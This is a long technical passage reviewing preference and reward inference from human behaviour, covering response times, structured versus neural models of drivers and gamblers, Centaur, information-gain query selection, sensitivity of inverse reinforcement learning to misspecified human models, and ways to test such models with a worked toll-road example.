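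Response times don't correct for a judge's mistaken beliefs. If a judge is sure the treasure grid wraps around, they will quickly choose the segment that leads to a dead end, and the learner will infer a strong preference for it. Response times also can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that always chooses what it likes least, because that agent could choose just as fast. The drift-diffusion model excludes this agent by assuming that evidence favours the option with the higher reward.

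### Whether datasets record response times

Echenique and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the standard preference datasets for language models did not yet record response times. MultiPref is an exception, but its times seem to cover more than the choice between the two responses. Timestamps alone are therefore not enough to make these methods useful.

New datasets could record more useful times with little extra work. The software would need to separate reading from deciding, for example by letting judges reveal the answer buttons once they have read both responses. It would also need to ask for ratings and explanations only after the choice. An anonymous code for each judge would let the learner compare answers from the same person, as ResponseRank requires. Repeating some questions would help show whether a judge's fast answers are more consistent than their slow ones.

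## How much data each approach needs

A learner that records response times gets more information from each answer. A more structured model of the observed agent can also reduce the data needed, because the learner doesn't have to discover what the designer has already built in. In an experiment with a self-driving car that plans around a human driver, Swamy and colleagues found that this reduction depended heavily on which situations the data covered.

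### Merging in front of another driver

The self-driving car has to merge. It earns the most reward by merging in front of a human driver, who then slows down to make room. It earns less if it lets the driver pass and merges behind them.

The simulated driver plans ahead by maximising the kind of weighted sum that the grey-box learner assumes. The driver also knows the self-driving car's plan, as the learner assumes, though no real driver would. The first comparison therefore shows how much data a structured model saves when its assumptions are exactly right.

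Swamy and colleagues compared the grey-box learner and the black-box neural network with a model-free learner, which has no model of the driver and learns a policy for the car by trial and error.

The grey-box and black-box learners both began with recordings of the driver alone on the road. The researchers then gave the black-box learner three kinds of further data:

| Data | How the self-driving car behaved during collection | What the black-box learner achieved |
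|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | It drove at constant speed near the driver | No improvement |
| On-policy | It planned with the network's latest predictions | No improvement |
| Idealised | It followed the best plan for the true simulated driver | Matched the grey-box learner, with about ten times as much data |

The grey-box learner needed only the off-policy data. It merged in front of the driver even before receiving any, and its reward rose as the data arrived.

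The tenfold figure is therefore a best case for the network. To collect idealised data, the researchers had to know exactly how the driver would respond, which is what the network was supposed to learn. They also write in the text that the network reached the grey-box learner's performance, but in a caption that it still waited, on average, for the driver to pass.

The model-free learner used several orders of magnitude more data than the other two and never came close to their performance. It did poorly partly because it had to learn how the cars move as well as how the driver reacts, while the others could plan with the correct equations of motion.

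### Why more data didn't help the network

After training on data from a driver with no other cars around, the grey-box and black-box learners made almost the same predictions, but those predictions changed differently when the self-driving car changed its plan. The black-box network had no examples of the driver reacting to another car, so it predicted nearly the same moves whatever the car did. Under those predictions, merging in front would cause a collision, so the car waited. The grey-box model included a weight for avoiding other cars, so it predicted that the driver would slow down.

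On-policy data did not correct the network. The car kept waiting, so the driver never had to give way, and the new data contained no examples of giving way.

Suppose that merging in front of another driver earns 5 if the driver brakes and −20 if not, while waiting earns 2. Merging is better only if the chance of braking is above 88%. A learner that starts with an estimate of 50% will wait every time, so even a thousand attempts will give it no data on whether the driver would have braked. On-policy data are also the usual remedy for compounding error, but they cover only the states that the policy reaches.

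The off-policy data included some mild reactions by the driver to a car passing nearby. Unlike the network, the grey-box learner could extrapolate from these to the strong reaction that a merge requires, because the same weight determines how the driver responds to distant and close cars.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that better exploration could solve the problem without idealised data. The car would sometimes have to try merging even when it predicts a poor outcome, which requires more data and reduces its reward. Recordings of people merging around each other might also help.

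The grey-box learner's fitted weight for avoiding other cars was above zero by luck, since a driver alone on the road provides no evidence about how much they want to avoid other cars. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this learner would also have waited if it had started from a different point and learned from off-policy data without any reactions. On-policy data might not have helped it either.

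### Drivers who don't fit the model

The researchers then changed the simulated driver in eight ways but kept the grey-box model the same. For example, one driver had blind spots and another planned only one step ahead. The most hostile driver wanted to stay in front of the self-driving car instead of keeping away from it.

The grey-box learner did better at first with all of these drivers. With enough data, mostly of the idealised kind, the network caught up in most cases but never outperformed the grey-box learner.

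This may mean that a structured model can tolerate false assumptions, but there is another explanation. Some of the changes made the driver slower, which made merging easier. With the hostile driver, the grey-box learner made two errors that happened to cancel. It overestimated how much the driver would slow down, and its planner looked only a short way ahead.

Suppose that pushing in front of the hostile driver reduces reward by 3 over the next few steps but increases it by 10 later. A short-sighted planner with accurate predictions counts only the loss, so it waits. If its model wrongly predicts that the driver will make room, the same planner merges and gets the later gain. A planner that looked further ahead would merge even with accurate predictions.

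Swamy and colleagues therefore don't expect the result to hold generally. In other environments, wrong predictions could make a short-sighted planner perform worse. They expect that, on average, black-box learners will overtake structured ones when they have enough data from the right situations.

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, which compares models of people in highway driving and in handing over objects, also finds that how closely a model's behaviour resembles people's does not reliably predict how well a robot trained with that model performs. The relationship differed between the two tasks, and the ranking of the models by similarity to people changed with how the researchers represented the trajectories.

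### An earlier version with different results

In the first version of the paper, from January 2019, Swamy and colleagues used a different task, in which the self-driving car starts behind the human driver and does best by making the driver move aside. On-policy data worked much better here, and the network almost matched the grey-box learner, though it needed about a hundred times as much data. On-policy data probably worked better because a car driving forward from behind another will provoke a reaction even if its predictions are poor.

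The network also overtook the grey-box learner when the driver was different enough from the model:

| Simulated driver | Which learner did better in the end |
|---|---|
| Has blind spots | Grey-box |
| Swerves if the other car turns slightly towards their lane | Grey-box |
| Dislikes having a car in their blind spot | Grey-box |
| Can turn and accelerate only half as sharply | Grey-box |
| Minds cars more in some directions than in others | Network, after about 900 samples |
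| Plans one step ahead instead of five | Network, after about 500 samples |
| Drives slowly and stops in panic when a car comes close behind | Network, by a wide margin |

Some of the grey-box learner's wins are weak evidence, because the swerving driver started in the same lane as the self-driving car and the swerving rule therefore had no effect.

For the driver who planned one step ahead, the grey-box learner stopped improving after about 250 samples, because its model could not reproduce that planning with any choice of weights. The network kept improving until about 1,000 samples. With only a few hundred samples, a learner would therefore do better using the grey-box model than the network, even though the grey-box model is wrong about how the driver plans.

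According to the revised paper, random predictions can be as useful as accurate ones when a car starts behind a person and accelerates to move them out of the way. The first version's task is very similar, so it may be a weak test of how well either learner models the driver. The factors of ten and a hundred also come from simulated drivers in two small tasks, so neither is a reliable guide to how much data a new project will need.

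In both versions, when the researchers trained the learners on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones, the grey-box model usually did better. In the first version, this was true even for drivers with whom the network would have outperformed it after retraining. A designer who expects new kinds of drivers and can't retrain for each has a reason to prefer the grey-box model, even if a network fits the existing data better.

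### Starting a network from a psychological theory

A learner could use a structured model while it has little data and rely on a flexible one later. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, tried a version of this on real people choosing between gambles, aiming to predict what share would choose each one.

Their starting point was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological theory of such choices. It adds up a gamble's expected value, the effects of four tendencies and some random noise. The tendencies are to assume the worst outcome, to treat all outcomes as equally likely, to care about whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and to avoid immediate regret. The method has three steps:

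1. Generate a large number of gambles and calculate what BEAST predicts for each. This requires no people.
2. Train a neural network to reproduce these predictions.
3. Continue training the network on real choices, in very small steps, so that it corrects the theory without forgetting it.

In the first step, they generated about 100,000 problems for one competition in predicting human choices and 85,000 for another. The 2015 competition had 90 problems, 30 of them for testing. In this table, the typical error is the root mean square difference between the predicted and actual shares, in percentage points:

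| Method, 2015 competition | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Network trained only on human choices | 27 |
| BEAST | 10 |
| Competition winner, a small extension of BEAST | 9.4 |
| Best earlier combination of BEAST and machine learning | 8.4 |
| Network pre-trained on BEAST | 7.3 |

In the 2018 competition, which had 210 problems, the pre-trained network's typical error was 6.9 points, compared with 7.5 for the winning entry and 8.4 for an updated BEAST. The differences between the best methods are uncertain because scores on small sets of problems vary. When Bourgin and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 210 problems from a larger dataset, BEAST's error varied considerably.

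They therefore collected that larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. This let them measure how the benefit of pre-training changes as human data accumulate:

| Human problems used for training | Typical error without pre-training | Typical error with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 (1%) | 19.7 | 12.6 |
| About 420 (4%) | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| About 10,400 (100%) | 9.7 | 9.7 |

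The theory made a very large difference when there were about 100 problems. It made almost none with the largest number of problems, though the pre-trained network still finished training in fewer passes through the data.

Wrong assumptions limited the grey-box learner when the driver planned one step ahead, but those in BEAST didn't limit the final result. The theory only set the network's starting point, so the data could override it. The finished network is, however, a direct behaviour model. It predicts choices without separating what people want from how they misjudge probabilities, and Bourgin and colleagues acknowledge giving up some of the theory's interpretability.

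### How theories and networks compare on large datasets

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 choice problems to find out which assumptions cost accuracy. Instead of comparing one theory with one network, they built a series of models with fewer and fewer restrictions. The more restricted ones predict choices with the Boltzmann rule, using a value for each gamble that they calculate from its outcomes $x_i$ and their probabilities $p_i$:

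$$V(A) = \sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i)$$

The function $u$ gives the subjective value of an amount of money, and $\pi$ gives the weight people put on a probability. If losses count double, an even chance of winning or losing $100 has a value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, so most people will refuse it.

*Expected utility theory* lets $u$ vary but uses the true probabilities. *Prospect theory* lets both functions vary. Economists and psychologists usually write down a formula for each function, but Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to learn the functions' shapes from the data. After training on about a quarter of the data, the learned $u$ beat every formula they tested. The learned prospect theory did so after about a fifth. With less data, the formulas were better.

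The next model drops the weighted sum and calculates $V(A)$ with any function of the gamble's outcomes and probabilities. The last one is an unconstrained network that takes in both gambles together, so the value of one can depend on what the other offers. Peterson and colleagues tested the models on about 1,000 new problems, and report how often four of them predicted which gamble most people chose:

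| Model | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with learned $u$ | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory with learned $u$ and $\pi$ | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

Predictions of the exact shares improved most when the model let the two gambles affect each other's value. This matters for preference learning because a Bradley–Terry reward model also gives each option a score that doesn't depend on the alternative. That assumption is false for these gambles, but it doesn't make predictions of the majority's choice much less accurate, since prospect theory and the unconstrained network differ by only about 2.5 percentage points in total.

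The mixture of theories restores structure by combining two versions of $u$ and two of $\pi$, with small networks that set the weight of each version based on both gambles. One version of $u$ treats gains and losses alike, while the other gives losses more weight. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model uses a fixed probability of choosing the worse gamble instead of this calculation. It predicted new choices about as well as the unconstrained network and learned from less data.

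So a structured model can still predict as well as an unconstrained network as data accumulate. But the researchers found this structure by studying where the unconstrained network outperformed the older theories, which means they needed the large dataset to design a model that could work with a smaller one.

These results describe groups of people, but Peterson and colleagues also adjusted the mixture to individual participants. It predicted their choices slightly better than prospect theory did (mean squared error of 0.058 versus 0.063). A system that learns one person's preferences can therefore start with a model of people in general and adapt it, instead of learning everything from that person's choices.

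Networks also predict choices well when people have to anticipate each other. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained a network on over 90,000 decisions from more than 2,400 two-player games. It predicted choices more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

### Centaur

The largest test of direct fitting is Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 70B and trained it on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments that they rewrote as text. The dataset contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Training adjusted only a set of added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's, and measured prediction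 error only on the words that recorded a participant's response.

The next table shows the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person actually made. It is the geometric mean, calculated from the average loss:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Existing cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
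| A gambling task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

With new participants, Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment. It also did better on new tasks, where we might expect a direct behaviour model to struggle. On one of these, a three-option task, the cognitive model was barely better than guessing. This task wasn't entirely new, because Psych-101 contained tasks of the same kind with two options and with more than three, though none with exactly three.

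These tests also gave Centaur each participant's earlier choices, which makes prediction easier. In a harder test, Binz and colleagues had it continue from its own responses instead. Its average score on a two-option gambling task was 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and its choices showed an amount of deliberate exploration similar to people's.

Centaur relies on the enormous amount of text used to train Llama as well as on ten million choices. That text contains many descriptions of how people behave, so ten million choices alone may not be enough to replace a theory. By contrast, the network in the driving experiment started with only recordings of one driver alone on the road.

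Critics have mainly questioned what Centaur's accuracy means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is moving away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. It adds that an earlier draft presented Centaur as the first unified model of human cognition, and that the researchers weakened this claim in the published version. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating a model's ability to reproduce human behaviour as a sign that it works as the mind does.

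Binz and colleagues have some evidence beyond predicted choices. The uncertainty in Centaur's predictions explained more of the variation in people's response times than the cognitive models did, and Centaur's internal activity predicted brain activity better after it was trained on the choices. But neither result identifies a part of Centaur that represents what a person wants.

The criticism makes little difference if the goal is only to predict choices, but it matters a great deal for a learner that has to act on people's preferences. Such a learner can predict choices accurately and still infer a useless reward, as happened in Shah and colleagues' mazes.

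### Choosing better questions

A learner can also save data by choosing which comparisons to ask for. Christiano and colleagues did this by training several reward models and showing the judge pairs on which they disagreed. Zhou and Biyik instead choose the pair with the highest *information gain*, which is how much the learner expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward:

$$I(Q) = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid Q, \theta)\big]$$

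Here $Q$ is a pair of segments, $y$ is the judge's answer, and $\theta$ is one possible set of parameters for the reward model. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's overall uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if $\theta$ were known, because the judge's answers are noisy.

Suppose the learner considers many reward models plausible, and each predicts the probability that the judge will prefer the first segment:

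| Predictions of the plausible reward models | Overall uncertainty | Uncertainty from noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predict 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| All predict 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half predict 95%, half predict 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The learner should ask about the last pair. The answer for the second pair is just as hard to predict, but it can't show which reward model is right because every model assigns each option a 50% chance.

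To calculate this, the learner needs a sample of plausible reward models. Training many separate networks is slow. Tracking the uncertainty in every weight of a single network takes a table with as many entries as the square of the number of weights, so 100,000 weights would need ten billion entries. Zhou and Biyik reduce the problem with a method called PreferenceEKF:

1. Train a reward model briefly on a small set of answers, and record how its weights change.
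2. Find the few directions in which the weights changed most, and represent each possible reward model by its position along those directions.
3. Keep a normal distribution over these positions, and draw sample reward models from it.
4. Ask about the pair with the highest information gain.
5. Update the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for revising an estimate after each new observation, then return to step 3.

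With 100 directions, the table would have only 10,000 entries. On simulated control tasks, PreferenceEKF needed as many comparisons as four other ways of tracking uncertainty, or sometimes fewer. It was also much faster, and the policies trained on its reward models were competitive with those from the other methods.

The saving comes from the choice of questions, since Zhou and Biyik keep the ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the judge. The learner can therefore still mistake a judge's false belief for a preference, and more informative questions may only make it confident in that error sooner. The information gain formula would work with a richer model of the judge, because it needs only a probability for each answer. The parameters $\theta$ could then include the judge's beliefs, and the learner could choose questions that distinguish a false belief from an unusual preference.

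## Testing the model of the agent, and what a wrong one does

If a learner's model of the observed agent is wrong, more data can make it more certain of a false conclusion. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or waits. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing earns a reward that the learner has to infer. Finishing early is slightly better, so a rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never. Alice actually cares about the task but puts it off until the last day.

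One learner assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she did the task, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to the task being worth less than the effort.

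A simplified version shows why. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that Alice cares. A careful Alice works on any given day with probability 0.9 if she cares and 0.001 if she doesn't, while a random Alice works with probability 0.5 either way. The first learner assigns equal probability to these two types. The second assigns equal probability to these two and a third type, a procrastinator. A procrastinator who cares works with probability 0.01 on each of the first eight days and 0.9 on the ninth. One who doesn't care works with probability 0.001 on any given day.

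| What the learner has seen | P(Alice cares), without procrastination | P(Alice cares), with procrastination |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Six days of waiting | 1.5% | 32% |
| Eight days of waiting | 0.4% | 32% |
| Eight days of waiting, then work | 40% | 99.5% |

The first learner counts each day of waiting as new evidence that Alice doesn't care, although a single habit explains all the waiting. Her behaviour on the last day should be enough to show whether she cares, but this learner can only attribute it to randomness.

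Mistakes about what the agent can do, what it knows or what it is planning cause similar errors. If the learner wrongly thinks someone could have taken an action, it may infer that they dislike that action. Predictive accuracy may not reveal the mistake. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly, while one that understands the goal but misjudges two of the steps predicts only 98%.

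### How far a small error can spread

A learner can infer a badly wrong reward even when its model of the agent is nearly correct. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show this for continuous actions, such as a steering angle. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's. For any limit on this error, however small, and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who falls within the limit but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half its largest possible value.

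The proof gives this person a habit that appears under one particular reward. For example, if an action is a number between 0 and 1, that reward might make the person a billion times more likely to choose numbers in a window one trillionth wide. Only about 0.1% of their choices fall in the window, so the KL divergence is about 0.02. But an action recorded inside the window is overwhelming evidence for that reward, and a learner whose model of the person omits the habit will miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the habit would have to affect exactly the actions in the data.

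They also prove a reassuring result under stronger conditions. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and $D$ the average KL divergence in the states the person visits. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

The constant $c$ measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves downwards as the reward parameters change. The argument is easiest to follow with unlimited data:

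1. The learner chooses the reward that best explains the behaviour under its model, so the inferred reward fits at least as well as the true one.
2. No model can fit better than the person's real action probabilities, and under the learner's model the true reward fits worse than these by exactly $D$. The inferred reward can therefore beat the true one by at most $D$.
3. If the fit falls off steeply away from its best point, two rewards that fit almost equally well must be close together.

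With $c = 0.5$ and $D = 0.02$, the squared error is at most 0.08, so the reward error is at most 0.28. To halve this limit, the designer has to cut the model's error to a quarter.

The curvature condition roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. It fails even in some simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. The guarantee also weakens when choices are nearly certain, because such choices give little information about how strong a preference is.

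Hong and colleagues also bound $D$ for particular biases, but these bounds can be too loose to use. One of their gridworlds has five actions, rewards of at most 4 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person's beliefs about where moves lead are off by 0.1, the bound on the divergence is 10,000. Even a divergence of 5 would mean that the model typically gives the person's action less than a hundredth of its real probability.

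Their experiments were more encouraging. In gridworlds and Lunar Lander, a smaller error in the model generally went with a smaller error in the reward. In one test, the researchers trained a clone on recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander and treated it as the true agent. They then gave the learner models that mixed the clone with a near-optimal player, and the reward error fell as the clone's share rose. But the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and every change to the mixture moved the model directly towards the true agent, whereas a designer who adds a bias to a model doesn't know whether it makes the model more accurate.

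### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which wrong assumptions about the agent leave the inferred reward usable, given unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards for "usable" requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. They apply both standards to three common models of the agent, including maximum causal entropy, in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random.

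| What the learner assumes | Wrongly modelled agents whose best policies it still finds | Wrongly modelled agents whose ranking of policies it still finds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | None | None |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | Any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | Boltzmann-rational agents with a different $\beta$ |
| The agent follows maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Agents of the same kind with a different bonus for randomness |

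The Boltzmann assumption is therefore much safer than assuming optimality, but mainly for finding the best option. Suppose three restaurants are worth 10, 9 and 0 to someone who visits them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. A Boltzmann learner correctly identifies their favourite, but if that restaurant closes, the learner will send them to the one worth 0.

A wrong $\beta$ doesn't change the ranking, because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to cover demonstrators who are more or less noisy than the learner assumes. It also considers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the goal, and finds that the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator does. The result excludes demonstrators who never vary their actions.

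None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about how the environment responds. Suppose a slightly short-sighted person values a reward at 98% as much for each step it is delayed, while the learner assumes 99%. Entering a room gives a reward of 980, and leaving it one step later gives −1,000. These cancel for the person, since 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0. The learner sees that the person is indifferent to the room and can conclude that it doesn't matter. But if 99% is the right rate for judging the person's interests, each visit is a net loss of 10. A wrong probability can cause a similar error if rare large gains and frequent small losses cancel at one probability but not at another.

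Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a slightly wrong discount rate does not guarantee a roughly correct reward, contrary to what they first expected. They measure the distance between rewards from 0, when both rank policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 from the true one, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

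They also prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. A Boltzmann-rational person who prefers one option by 0.002 chooses it 50.05% of the time. If the learner records 49.95%, it infers the opposite preference. The distance ignores the size of the rewards, which makes this result less worrying. Someone who is almost indifferent loses very little if we get their preference wrong, at least in the situation where we observed it.

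The discount example is harder to dismiss, but it depends on large rewards that nearly cancel out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner might avoid such cases by considering only certain kinds of reward function, provided the true one is among them.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, and for measuring errors by the distance between parameters. A very small reward and its negative are close by that measure but lead to opposite behaviour. Still, the two sets of results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate look for the worst case among all possible rewards, while Hong and colleagues' experiments show what happened with a few particular biases. A designer can't use either to predict how a particular model will do with particular people.

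### When a bias helps

A bias can even make someone's preferences easier to infer, if the learner models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic. There were four possible reward functions, some of which put more weight on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. The learner knew how far ahead the driver planned:

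| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability the learner gave to the true reward | Similarity of the fitted reward to the true one (1 is a perfect match) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

With four equally likely rewards, 25% is what the learner would get by guessing, so the best driver revealed almost nothing.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in 20 small random environments. They tested several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and false beliefs about chance. Every type of bias except one, which was based on how people perceive gains and losses, had some setting at which the biased agent revealed more about its preferences than a perfectly rational one.

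The benefit disappears if the learner uses the wrong model. A learner that treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Choosing the right type of bias was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption, even when the learner got the strength of the bias wrong. For example, a learner that modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality when the agent actually planned only a few steps ahead. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, because an assumption can work well on average without being safe for every reward. But Chan and colleagues simulated one bias at a time, and people have several.

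### Five tests

The designer therefore has to test the model on the kind of agent and task it is for. Inferred rewards can differ in scale, so it is better to compare them as Shah and colleagues did, by planning with one reward and scoring the resulting plan with the other.

A designer can test the model of the agent by checking whether the learner recovers a reward that is already known. The first test uses simulated agents that follow the model exactly. If the learner can't recover their rewards, there is an error in the code or the data don't contain enough information. Success doesn't show that the model fits people, who may have biases it leaves out. The designer can add such biases to the simulated agents to see how much they would distort the inferred rewards. The designer can then give real people a reward, such as points in a game, and check whether the learner recovers it. This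 can reveal a wrong model of how they plan, but it can't show that they plan in the same way when pursuing their own goals. They may also care about things that earn no points. If there are many cases with known rewards, they can also be used to train the learner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a learner this way to predict rewards from behaviour, without a hand-written model of the agent's biases.

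We can test the model by changing what the agent believes. If we give two random groups different information about the same task, their behaviour may differ, but the inferred reward should be the same. Marklund and Van Roy's simulated judges, who disagreed about whether a grid wrapped around, provide a test of this kind. If the inferred reward differs, either the learner is mistaking a belief for a preference or the information has changed what people want. The designer should ask participants what they believe, since some may not have noticed or trusted the information. This test can't detect a bias that affects both groups equally. It also can't detect an agent that always tries to do badly, because the learner could infer the same reversed reward from both groups.

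The designer can fit the same data with several plausible models of the agent, such as one with plain Boltzmann noise, one that is short-sighted and one with false beliefs. If the models give very different rewards, the conclusion depends on the choice of model. Fit alone is a poor way to choose between them, since a model can predict behaviour well and still yield a useless reward. Agreement between the models is reassuring only if they differ in the assumptions most likely to be wrong.

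Testing a learned reward in new situations can show whether the learner mistook a feature of the original environment for one of the person's preferences. The designer can move the walls, change the prices or remove the favourite option, then check whether the old reward still predicts what people choose. The most useful predictions are about decisions where different goals call for different actions. Steinhardt and Evans similarly suggest focusing on predictions tied to the reward. One new situation isn't enough, because errors can cancel by luck, as they did when Swamy and colleagues' car merged in front of a hostile driver. This test also can't detect a bias that people have in both the old and new situations.

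One way to test the model is to train a policy on the inferred reward and have the person whose preferences were inferred compare the resulting behaviour with alternatives. This can expose mistakes nobody thought of, and the designer doesn't need to know the true reward. But the person may miss damage they can't see, or approve of a bad plan because of the same false belief that misled the learner. They should therefore see the whole outcome and learn the relevant facts before judging.

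### A worked example

Suppose a designer wants a navigation app to learn how much its users value a minute of their time. A toll road costs £3 and saves 20 minutes. The app shows the correct estimate to 100 randomly chosen users and an old estimate of 10 minutes to another 100. Earlier choices between toll roads that differed only in price gave $\beta = 1.5$, with rewards measured in pounds.

In the first group, 82 users take the toll road. The log-odds are ln(82/18), or about 1.5, and dividing by $\beta$ gives a net benefit of £1. The time saved must therefore be worth £4, or 20p a minute. In the second group, 18 users take the toll road, so its net benefit is −£1 and the time saved is worth £2.

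| | Users shown 20 minutes | Users shown 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the time saved | £4 | £2 |
| Value of a minute, if the learner assumes everyone expects to save 20 minutes | 20p | 10p |
| Value of a minute, if the learner uses the estimate each group saw | 20p | 20p |

Because the groups are random, a minute should be worth about the same to both. The learner that ignores beliefs fails this test, with a difference of 10p between the groups and a standard error of 1.2p. The learner that uses the displayed estimates passes, but the standard error of its difference is 1.9p, so the test could easily miss a real difference of 2p or 3p.

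A rival model assumes that users dislike tolls so much that each pound feels like £1.50. If a minute is worth 30p and $\beta = 1$, the toll road has a net appeal of 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 for the first group and 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 for the second, which exactly match the observed log-odds. The rival model also explains the earlier choices between toll roads, so it passes the belief test too. More data of these kinds cannot distinguish the two models.

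### When rival models disagree

The designer can limit the app to recommendations that follow from both models. Suppose the designer considers the extra dislike of tolls a bias and counts a £3 toll as £3. Under the first model, the toll road is then the better choice if it saves more than 15 minutes, while under the rival model it only has to save more than 10. If one of the models is right, the app can safely recommend the toll road when it saves more than 15 minutes and the free road when the toll road saves less than 10. For savings in between, it can show both routes and let the user choose.

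If the app has to decide, it can keep both models and weigh their answers. For a saving of 14 minutes, the toll road is worth −£0.20 under the first model and +£1.20 under the rival. With equal weights the average is +£0.50, so the app would recommend the toll road. Averaging requires the rewards to be in the same units, or the model with the larger numbers will dominate. A more cautious app would choose the route with the better worst case, which is the free road. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) takes a similar approach, seeking a policy that performs well under any reward function in a given set.

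A better solution is to ask a question for which the models predict different answers. Suppose the extra dislike applies to paying money but not to receiving it. The app could offer users £2.50 to arrive ten minutes later. Those ten minutes are worth £2 to them under the first model and £3 under the rival, so the first model predicts that 68% will accept and the rival predicts 38%. If 14 out of 20 accept, the odds shift by a factor of about 70 in favour of the first model. If almost everyone accepts, both models are probably wrong.

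If the rival model is right, the designer still has to decide whether the dislike of tolls is a bias, and can't tell from the users' choices. If it is a genuine preference, the £3 toll should count as £4.50, and the rival model then recommends the toll road when it saves more than 15 minutes, as the first model does.

### Equivalent tests for a direct behaviour model

A direct behaviour model has no reward to recover, so the designer tests its predictions and actions. The designer can train a clone on a simulated agent whose performance is known, then let the clone act by itself. Its score over whole runs shows whether errors build up, which its accuracy on recorded states does not. With human data, the test set should contain people and occasions that are absent from the training set. If both sets contain moments from the same journeys, the model can score well by recognising those journeys.

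Changing people's beliefs can also test a network fitted to behaviour, but here the purpose is to check whether its predictions still hold. A network trained only on users who saw the 20-minute estimate will predict that 82% of users will take the toll road, whatever estimate they saw. Its error on the second group shows that the accuracy of its predictions depends on what people believe, but not which belief matters or what the users want. The designer can add the displayed estimate as an input and train on both groups.

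The designer can also train several networks from different random starting points instead of using rival theories. If the networks disagree about a situation, the training data probably don't cover it well, and the system can ask for help. But the networks may all make the same mistake if the data have a gap, for example if no driver in the recordings ever has to give way.

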